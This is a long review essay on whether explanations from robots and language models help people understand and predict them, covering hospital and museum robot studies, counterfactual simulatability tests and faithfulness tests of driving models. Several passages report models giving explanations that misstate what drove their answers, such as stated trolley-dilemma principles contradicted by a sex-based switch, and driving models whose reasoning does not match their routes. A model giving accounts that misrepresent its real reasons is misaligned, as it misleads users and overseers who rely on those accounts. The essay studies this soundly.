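The fall in test scores needs some caution because the correlation uses 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, so it counts some people several times. Anyone who had asked for an explanation also left the unlearnable group for that question, so the heavy users who remained in it were the ones who hadn't asked. The tutorial result is weak because only two questions tested what the tutorial taught, and in the published questionnaire they are almost the same question about the button that silences an alarm.

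Even if the fall in knowledge wasn't real, people's confidence rose without a rise in their knowledge. If Gebellí and colleagues had only asked staff whether they understood the robot, they would have concluded that staff had learned a great deal from using it. A single general question would have had the same problem, because its answers closely followed the ratings for individual topics (r = 0.80). The scout-robot study measured understanding only by self-report, so its results may also reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

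This kind of misplaced confidence could matter on a ward. A robot that reports a closed door whenever it finds no way in will presumably also report one when a trolley blocks an open doorway. A nurse who believes the robot recognises door handles will think it has malfunctioned. If she is sure, she has little reason to press the button that would correct her belief.

However, the study can't show whether the explanations helped. Staff chose whether to press the button, and those who did may already have been more curious. The study also had no comparison group working with a robot that never explained itself.

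### An experiment in an entrance hall

Researchers can also randomly assign people to explanations outside a laboratory. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot unattended in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days. The robot scored each person it detected by how engaged they seemed and its confidence in the detection. It then waved at the person with the highest score, or gave a general greeting if nobody scored highly enough.

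The 92 people who used the robot's tablet and had not met the robot before each received one of three messages about its latest decision. The first only described the decision. The second added an automatically generated reason, for instance that the robot had tried to attract Person A because that person was looking at it. The third also described what the robot would have done if that reason had not applied. Everyone then imagined an extra person in the scene and predicted what the robot would do. A correct answer gained a point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" scored zero.

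The average scores were 0.06 with the description, 0.23 with the reason, and 0.03 with the reason and the alternative. Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved prediction, but that adding the alternative cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the longer message may have been too much to take in.

The published averages offer weaker support than this. A difference of 0.17 points between groups of about 30, with standard deviations of about 0.9, would be far from significant in a simple comparison. Random assignment allows a causal conclusion in principle, but a firm one would need many more people.

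### What people would ask a household robot

When several reasons were available, Love's robot picked one at random, with no information about what the passer-by wanted to know. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) instead collected the questions people have for robots. They recruited 100 people online and showed each four or five short videos and two written scenarios, drawn at random from a pool of 22. In the videos, robots did household jobs such as folding clothes and cooking shrimp. In the texts, a robot listed what it had done while its owner was out, and a few of the lists included a mishap such as a broken plate.

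After each scenario, participants wrote two questions about what they had seen and two more that a robot like this should be able to answer. They also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Wachowiak and colleagues discarded 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, which left 1,893 questions. One researcher sorted these into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and chose the same category as the first for 79 per cent of them.

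| What the question is about | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | What temperature it cooked the food at | 417 | 21.4% |
| Abilities | Whether it can do the job faster | 245 | 12.6% |
| How the task went | Whether closing the cupboard was easy | 209 | 10.7% |
| Why it did something | Why it put the eggs in the fridge | 190 | 9.8% |
| Surroundings | Whether the cat was afraid of it | 157 | 8.1% |
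| Time | How long tidying the room took | 126 | 6.5% |
| How it knew something | How it tells clean dishes from dirty ones | 125 | 6.4% |
| Mental states | Whether it enjoyed the task | 120 | 6.2% |
| Potential problems | What happens if it drops some clothing | 118 | 6.1% |
| How it decided | How it picked the items for a lunchbox | 106 | 5.4% |
| Future actions | Whether it will dry the dishes next | 83 | 4.3% |
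| Technical details | Whether it needs charging | 52 | 2.7% |

The numbers add up to 1,948, presumably because some questions fell into two categories. About one question in eight concerned abilities. One in ten concerned reasons, or 15 per cent if we include questions about how the robot decided. Only 6 per cent concerned mental states as the researchers defined them. Of those 120 questions, 38 were about emotions, and most robots have no internal state that could make an answer to them true. Another 58 were about the robot's beliefs or its understanding of a task. Someone who asks how a robot knew that a dish was dirty is also asking what it perceived, so more than 6 per cent of the questions concerned mental states in the functional sense.

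Participants rated questions about potential problems as most important (4.01 on a five-point scale), closely followed by questions about how the robot knew something. They rated why-questions (3.58) and questions about mental states (3.53) lowest. The differences are modest, and participants were rating questions they had thought of themselves.

The robots in the experiments on understanding and trust mostly reported their current action, sensor readings or confidence. Few told people what they could do, and hardly any described how they would handle a problem that had not yet arisen. The third message in the entrance hall came closest to this, since it described what the robot would have done in different circumstances, but it did not improve people's predictions.

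Part of this mismatch comes from what people had already seen. Questions about the details of what the robot did made up 36 per cent of those asked after the written scenarios but only 16 per cent after the videos. Someone watching R5 in its pen could see most of what it did, but someone who comes home to a kitchen that a robot has tidied can't.

A robot also needs different records for different questions. It can say whether the milk had expired only if it stored that detail at the time. To answer questions about its abilities, it needs a list of them or a program that can predict which tasks it will complete. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such records may make up the answer.

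The questions people ask are a poor guide to what they have misunderstood. Only 17 of the 245 questions about abilities were about limits, such as what would be too heavy to lift. A person who assumes that a robot sees as well as she does has no reason to ask about its eyesight, so a robot that waits to be asked may never correct her.

People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts. Details of what the robot did made up 23 per cent of their questions, compared with 16 per cent for more experienced people. The experienced group, which had only 24 participants, asked more about potential problems, decisions and abilities. Participants saw each robot only once, on a screen, so their questions might change after a month with it at home.

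### When people want an explanation

The low rating for why-questions seems to conflict with an earlier study by Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024). They showed 186 people 16 videos of seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and inabilities, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Explaining why was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. In *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a news item from his doctoral training centre, Wachowiak says people want an explanation when, for example, a robot violates a social norm or is unsure how to carry out a request.

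The two results are compatible if people want reasons mainly when something has gone wrong or looks odd. The robots in the question study mostly did their jobs successfully, so there was less to explain. The studies also compared different things, since people in one rated ways a robot might respond and people in the other rated their own questions.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) supports this reading. In scenarios where a robot helped clean a kitchen, people wanted an explanation more when its action surprised them. They preferred a short one that stated the robot's intention and the circumstances relevant to its decision. The researchers used these results to design a program that identifies surprising actions and explains them. But surprise depends on what the observer expected. A confident nurse who misunderstands the patrol robot might be surprised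 when it works correctly, and might not be surprised by a fault that fits her misunderstanding.

People may also want an explanation because a robot's signal has confused them. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup. They weren't told that the cup was slightly out of reach. The videos varied in how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. Viewers wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed them, as though it had refused to pick up a cup that it in fact couldn't reach.

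### Explanations in mental terms

A robot's appearance may encourage this kind of interpretation. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. Sixty saw a one-armed machine with a gripper, 60 saw Nao, a small humanoid, and 60 saw Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. For each of the same ten household actions, participants wrote the explanation they would expect their robot to give, producing 1,800 explanations in total.

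The share that referred to mental capacities was 64 per cent for the machine with the gripper, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. The high share for the gripper machine, the least human-like of the three, is more striking than the increase. The correlation with human-likeness was weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many tests they ran. They used only one robot at each level of human-likeness, so some other feature of the three pictures could also have produced the difference.

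However, these figures depend on a broad definition of a reference to a mental state. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire. Many of the explanations they counted therefore contained no word for a mental state. Nearly all the counted explanations referred to perception, desire or thinking, and only four mentioned feelings.

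Designing robots to explain themselves in the terms people expect can reinforce false beliefs about what the robots can do. One participant expected Nadine to explain an action by saying that it saw creases in the fabric. If a robot that cannot detect creases irons whatever is in the basket and gives this explanation, its owner will take it as confirmation that the robot can inspect clothes. She may then trust it to leave a delicate shirt alone if the shirt is already smooth. Because she expected the explanation, it will not prompt her to check.

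A robot's statement can mislead even when it corresponds to a real internal state. For example, "I saw you" is misleading if the robot detects only body heat. Some people also object to wording that refers to feelings. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61 per cent of people thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19 per cent thought it acceptable. Some of their own participants still wanted to ask robots about their emotions.

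There is little direct evidence on how often mental wording leads people to wrong predictions. R5's observers became more willing to say that the robot was thinking even as their accounts of it improved. Love and colleagues, however, suspect that their third message created a false impression. A person who reads that the robot would have approached Person C if C had been more engaged may conclude that it really wanted to talk to C and settled for A. The researchers did not collect the data to check this.

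In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck compared how useful people found explanations that cited a robot's beliefs, its goals or both. To test directly whether such explanations can mislead people about a robot's abilities, researchers could tell one group that a robot watered a plant because it saw that the soil was dry, and another that it did so because seven days had passed. Both groups would then predict whether the robot would water a plant that was already wet. If the robot runs on a timer, the first group should predict less accurately.

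Kopecka and Such suggest using less humanlike terms in a robot's explanations when people are likely to overestimate the robot. Their participants expected the machine with the gripper to mention sensors and scanning more often than the other two. People seem least likely to expect this language from a robot that looks human, where it might be most useful.

### Showing what a robot heard

A robot can also disclose what triggered its behaviour without describing its state of mind. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, studied this with the robot Pepper at a science museum in Paris. A simple program chose Pepper's replies using only the words its speech recogniser produced. For some visitors, chosen at random, a tablet on Pepper's chest displayed those words for three seconds after each thing they said. For the others, it stayed blank.

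Visitors who had the transcript looked at it longer than they looked at the robot. Rudaz and Licoppe tracked the gaze of 22 people in each group for three seconds after each of their first 20 remarks, a total of one minute per person. People with the transcript spent an average of 27 seconds looking at that part of the tablet and 18 seconds looking at the robot's head and body. People with a blank tablet spent an average of 6 seconds looking at the same part of the tablet and 38 seconds looking at the robot's head and body.

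In one conversation, a woman asked the robot to look up, and it declined. She told her companion that it scared her. He had read the transcript on the tablet and pointed out that the robot had heard "laver", to wash, instead of "lever", to raise. She had taken the reply as a refusal, but now she treated it as an answer to something else and repeated her request, stressing the misheard word. Of the 54 conversations recorded with a transcript, 23 included at least one reference to the transcript, and in 9 of them someone reinterpreted the robot's action in this way.

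Rudaz and Licoppe are cautious about robots displaying transcripts of what they hear, because a transcript can turn an exchange that seemed to be going well into a failure. If a robot misheard a greeting but happened to respond suitably, visitors would notice nothing wrong if its tablet were blank. Rudaz and Licoppe cite a study by Mellmann and colleagues (2024) in which people rated Pepper's communication skills higher when its tablet did not display its perceptions, goals and actions.

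But if a robot mishears a visitor and its reply happens to fit anyway, the visitor is left with a false belief about what the robot heard. That may not matter to someone chatting with Pepper for fun. A patient who asks a hospital robot to fetch a nurse needs to know if it heard something else, even if admitting the mistake makes the robot seem less capable.

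## Tests of whether a language model's explanation helps others predict it

A programmer could say in advance what would trigger each message on Pepper's tablet or R5's display. Many agents now get their explanations from a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer almost any question fluently, but its answers don't necessarily reflect what produced the action.

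A language model that explains a robot's action may have chosen the action itself, or it may only be describing another program's choice. The language model in Young's guide robot described a route that another program had planned. Researchers have mostly tested models that explain their own choices, by having a model answer a written question and then explain its answer. These tests did not use robots, but they compared thousands of explanations with what the model did next, many more than the robot experiments could.

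### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient, answers that he has heart disease, and gives his age as the main reason. An observer then reads about a second patient, who differs only in being much younger, and predicts the model's answer. If the explanation was right about age, it should help her predict a different answer. The researchers then ask the model about the second patient and check her prediction.

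The changed question is called a counterfactual, and the test measures counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test for language models' explanations. The paper defines the observer's mental model as a function that takes a new question and returns either a predicted answer or "cannot tell". A good explanation has to be general, so that it supports predictions about new questions, and precise, so that those predictions are right. "I stop for people" would be a very general explanation from the corridor robot, but imprecise if the robot ignores people who stand still.

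The result depends heavily on which changed questions the researchers choose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out a problem with one of Chen's examples, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The observer must predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She can understand the explanation perfectly and still get this wrong, because she doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

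An observer may also predict well without any explanation, especially if the two questions are nearly identical. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with explanations. Mayne and colleagues measure it both with and without them, then calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, because her mistakes fall by 30 per cent, from 30 to 21 in every 100 predictions. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent also gives 0.30, although it involves only three predictions in 100. A score of 1 means that explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't improve accuracy, and a negative score means that they reduced it. The score measures the net effect, so an improvement of nine predictions could consist of 15 that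 the explanations corrected and six that they made wrong.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, three proprietary (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) and two that anyone can download (Qwen 3 and Gemma 3). The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would leave soon, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

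Six of the seven sets of questions came from tables of records, which the researchers turned into sentences. For each record, they found others in the same table that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. This avoided impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The seventh set consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each set.

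Five language models acted as the observers. Each saw the original question, the answer and the changed question, and predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. The table gives the average results for seven of the 18 models. Its last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model that gave the explanation | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | All predictors wrong |
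|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction, with normalized gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no consistent advantage. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, scored highest.

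The gain depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the driving dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas.

Explanations about which employees would leave helped others predict the models' answers on average, even though 15 of the 18 models were wrong more often than right on that subject. A manager who read them could learn how the model judges employees without learning much about who will resign. The models also labelled their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. The labels were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, since "low" answers were correct slightly more often than the others. They were some guide to whether an explanation would help, because explanations improved prediction by 11.9 percentage points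 for "high" answers but only 4.5 for "low" ones.

### A principle that failed when the genders changed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. In each model for which they report a rate, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading. These figures may overstate how often explanations cause errors, because they include any cases that all five predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

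One of their examples is a version of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Each group includes two doctors and an executive, so the groups differ in sex but not in occupation.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Claude's explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures to harm others. GPT-5.2's was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. Neither explanation included the victims' sex as a reason. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing.

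| | Men in the car, women crossing | Women in the car, men crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the stated principle | Hit the barrier | Hit the barrier |
| Prediction from a rule of saving the women | Hit the barrier | Swerve |
| What both models chose | Hit the barrier | Swerve |

The stated principle implies the same answer in both cases, since swerving is just as active a choice when the pedestrians are men, but both models swerved in that case. All four answers fit a rule of saving the women, which neither explanation mentioned.

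This doesn't prove that either model followed such a rule. The researchers recorded one answer to each question, and a model that chose at random would switch about half the time. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary, which the researchers could have checked only by asking the question again. But randomness can't account for most of the errors. When the researchers asked two models the same questions many times, a predictor who knew each model's most common answers would have gained 78 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent.

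Explanations can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but did not mention race or marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job, the model answered that she earned less than that. Because both features changed at once, we can't tell which one mattered.

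Misleading explanations were not usually linked to sensitive features, though. In the income questions, they were about equally common whether or not race, sex or age had changed. In the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the changed feature was radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty putting complicated judgements into words and were not hiding social bias. That may be right for these records, but the two models' answers about the trolley suggest being more cautious about applying this conclusion to moral questions.

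### When people make the predictions

All of these predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a similar task to both language models and 28 volunteers. The volunteers were university students, from undergraduates to doctoral researchers, and most used language models often. Hong and Roth told them they were predicting a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions, but the answers came from GPT-4.

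One question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The volunteers then had to guess what it would answer if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In the first phase, they saw only the questions and the original answer. In the second, they also read GPT-4's explanation that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. The modification removes some of these objections but not others, and the explanation doesn't show which was decisive.

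Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalized gain of about 5 per cent. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The results depended on how the researchers had made the follow-up question.

| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
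| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Changing a word such as "all" or "most" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each percentage is based on 100 questions. With 700 predictions in each phase, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the overall improvement of 2 points could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, but everyone did the phase without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to it. The pattern still resembles the patrol-robot result, where confidence rose without a matching rise in knowledge. With or without explanations, volunteers did worse than a coin toss when the follow-up reversed an assumption.

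The volunteers' written reasons show that explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They helped little when the two questions were so similar that people already expected the same answer, or when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction.

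Language models appeared to benefit much more than people. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, by about 15. GPT-4.1 already predicted well without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The two strongest of Mayne's predictors also gained less than the other three, about 5 points compared with 11 or 12, and the difference remains if we normalize the gains.

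The comparison with people is unfair, however, because the volunteers had to choose an answer, while the model judges could decline to guess and the researchers counted each refusal as wrong. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 57 per cent of questions without explanations and 91 per cent with them, and its accuracy rose from 48 to 81 per cent. If we treat each refusal as a coin toss, accuracy rises from 69 to 85 per cent, which halves the gain. The same adjustment reduces GPT-4.1's gain in that condition from 15 percentage points to 7.

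The judges were also poor substitutes for people, since their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A large gain for language models therefore doesn't imply that a nurse or a porter would benefit as much.

### Whether any plausible explanation would help

An explanation can improve prediction without describing what caused the answer. Suppose a model judges people's incomes by their occupation, but its explanations cite their education. Managers tend to have more education than labourers, so an observer who relies on education will often predict the model's answers correctly. Mayne's changed questions don't rule this out, because they came from real records in which such features often change together.

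Explanations may also help by correcting a bias in the predictors. Mayne's predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. Without explanations, the three weaker predictors wrongly expected a change in 30 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model repeated its answer. Explanations roughly halved these rates. If the models repeated their answers on two thirds of the pairs, this correction alone would account for nearly all of the three predictors' gains. Telling the predictors that the model usually repeats its answer might have corrected some of this bias too.

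Mayne and colleagues tested the objection by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question. If any plausible explanation would do, the replacement should help just as much.

| Family whose answers the predictors had to predict | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's | Share of the gain that remained |
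|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. One pair of questions shows why the source of an explanation can matter. In the first, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than two years, while Claude's stressed that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 answered that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All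 five predictors predicted each model's second answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

But the objection is largely right about the size of the effect, since about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model than the one that gave the answer. Most of what the predictors learned was apparently general, such as which facts matter in judging whether an employee will leave.

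Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, but their comparison can't quite show this, because the outside models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the other model's behaviour. An outsider that had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's judgements might also have noticed how much weight it gives to short service. The advantage could also arise without introspection. If a model has learned a strong association between short service and resignation, that association could separately influence its answer and the explanation it writes afterwards. Researchers have tested introspection more directly by comparing models' reports with their internal states.

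When a robot uses a language model to explain the movements of a separate planner, the model is an outside explainer. Its explanation may be sensible and even useful, but it will miss anything specific to that planner unless the robot also gives the model the planner's records.

A second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), swapped explanations in a different task and found a similar pattern. Three models answered questions about short passages, and a language model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. When it read the step-by-step reasoning that Llama 3 had written before answering, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage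 rather than about Llama in particular.

In one example from the paper, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. One model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The judge could make this prediction from that fact about the passage, without any information about how the model makes decisions.

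The form of the explanation also mattered in this task. Justifications that the models wrote after answering improved prediction by only 3 to 4 points, while a simple template naming the sentence that most influenced the answer improved it by 10 to 17 points. The researchers identified that sentence by altering parts of the passage and observing how the answer changed. When another language model rewrote the same kind of evidence in more fluent prose, the improvement fell to about 2 points.

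Mayne and colleagues found the opposite. In the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, helped predictors more than reasoning, which averaged 722. The studies' results probably differ because their tasks did. Reasoning about a passage may contain the answer to the next question, while a long discussion of an employee may make the one factor that mattered hard to find.

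Hong and Roth answer the objection differently. They ask whether an explanation is useful, and do not claim that explanations which improve prediction are faithful. They accept that some may be persuasive text composed afterwards. Usefulness in this sense might be enough for a nurse who only wants to know whether the delivery robot will stop for her, but an engineer who has to correct the robot's behaviour needs the real cause, because changing a factor that only tends to accompany that cause would not correct the behaviour.

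### Predictors that don't need the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) question whether language models are suitable observers. They asked language models to predict how small text classifiers would label film reviews, news articles and short biographies. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent.

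Some predictors scored above 70 per cent after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the labels. They had apparently solved the task themselves and happened to make many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Two methods had exactly the same average score, but for biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other listed "scholarship" and "professor".

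Poché and colleagues show that trying to fix this by hiding the names, so that the predictor chooses between "Class 0" and "Class 1", creates a different problem. They wrote an explanation that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real explanation they tested.

These explanations came from outside tools and described classifiers, so the results don't transfer directly to language models' accounts of themselves. The normalized gain also offers some protection because it subtracts what the predictor can work out alone, but it doesn't separate insight into a model from hints about the task, which is why Mayne's swapped explanations are so important. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, adding more cases where the system is wrong, and always testing an explanation that only leaks the labels.

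*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined stranger behaviour and found less reason for optimism. The researchers searched real conversations for unexpected responses from language models, then changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program that picks random numbers. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They repeated every question, so a single random change of answer could not mislead them as it might in the trolley example.

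They then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. The tools often picked up both the relevant feature and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Access to a system's internal state therefore does not by itself make its behaviour predictable.

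Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. Training made them much better at this, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended prose gave weaker and mixed results. Their behaviour was probably harder to explain than the judgements in Mayne's tests. An employee record has 11 features, all visible in the question, and a sensible explanation will mention the few that usually matter. In one of Karvonen's cases, a light-hearted comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "hooked on being accepted" instead of "love being accepted", a cause few readers would think to look for.

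## Tests of whether a system's account matches its inner workings

An explanation can help an observer predict a system's behaviour without describing what produced it, as Mayne's swapped explanations showed. To find out whether an explanation is connected to the cause of an action, researchers have to interfere with the system. They can change the explanation and see whether the action changes, or change the cause and see whether the explanation changes. The results they should expect depend on how the explanation is produced. A program may read it from the controller that chose the action, a separate language model may write it from the robot's logs, or one neural network may produce both the action and the explanation.

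### Where a robot's words come from

R5's display was a read-out from its planner. Engineers can produce a similar read-out from a behaviour tree, a branching plan of checks and actions that a robot runs through many times a second. As in R5's plan, each element returns a status, and these statuses determine what the robot does next. Suppose the corridor robot drives on if a check called "path clear" succeeds and waits if it fails. A program can turn the failed check into "I am waiting because the path is not clear". *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) extends this to explanations of what would have had to be different for the robot to decide otherwise.

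A read-out is tied to the cause because the same signal selects both the action and the words. However, the words can be wrong if a check's label doesn't match what it tests. If an engineer changes the path-clear check so that it also fails when the battery is low, but doesn't rename it, the robot will report an obstacle that isn't there. The explanation also can't include more detail than the tree contains. If a neural network determines whether the path is clear, the robot can report the network's output but not the reason for it.

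*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes a system that turns a robot's camera images, sound recordings and internal readings into a layered summary, then uses a language model to explain from that summary why a task failed. The model has no other information about the cause. If a gripper drops a mug because its motor briefly lost power, and the summary doesn't include the motor's power, the model may attribute the drop to a slippery handle. Liu and colleagues found that the explanations helped a planner correct failures, which is some evidence that they were right, although picking up the mug again might work whatever had made it fall.

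Designers can combine the two approaches by having a language model put a behaviour tree's record into words, as researchers proposed in 2024 in an architecture for robot failures. The model then starts from the right facts but may leave some of them out. When Hong and Roth had a language model rewrite accurate evidence in more fluent prose, the evidence lost most of its value for prediction.

The third design is the vision-language-action model, a network that receives camera images and an instruction, then generates a passage of reasoning followed by movements. The reasoning usually becomes part of the input for the movements, so it can help cause them. But the network may instead learn to generate movements directly from the images and instruction, in which case the reasoning would come first without influencing them. Observers can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning influenced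 the movements.

### Editing a driving model's reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models by editing their reasoning. If a model had written that it would nudge left because a truck was blocking the right side, the researchers might change this to say it would nudge right because a truck was blocking the left. They then had the model plan its route again from the same images.

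Any change of wording may disturb a network slightly, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. They then measured how far the route moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from their published averages. Two of the models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, are versions of one system, and the later version had extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

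| Model and scenes | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning, and even its largest response was a fifth of its response to blanked cameras. A response that is small by this measure could still be a full response to the edit, because a car that nudges right instead of left may end up only a metre or two from its original route.

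Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched their routes. AutoVLA's route went to the side given in its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes from one set and 66 of 74 from the other. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

AutoVLA's words described its route best, but another model's route depended more on what its words meant. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may shape both its text and its route without the text having much influence on the route. An observer could use AutoVLA's stated direction to predict which way the car would go, but not to explain why it turned. The result for the Alpamayo models may be too harsh, because the researchers judged direction by where the route ended. On a road that bends left, a car could nudge right and still finish on the left.

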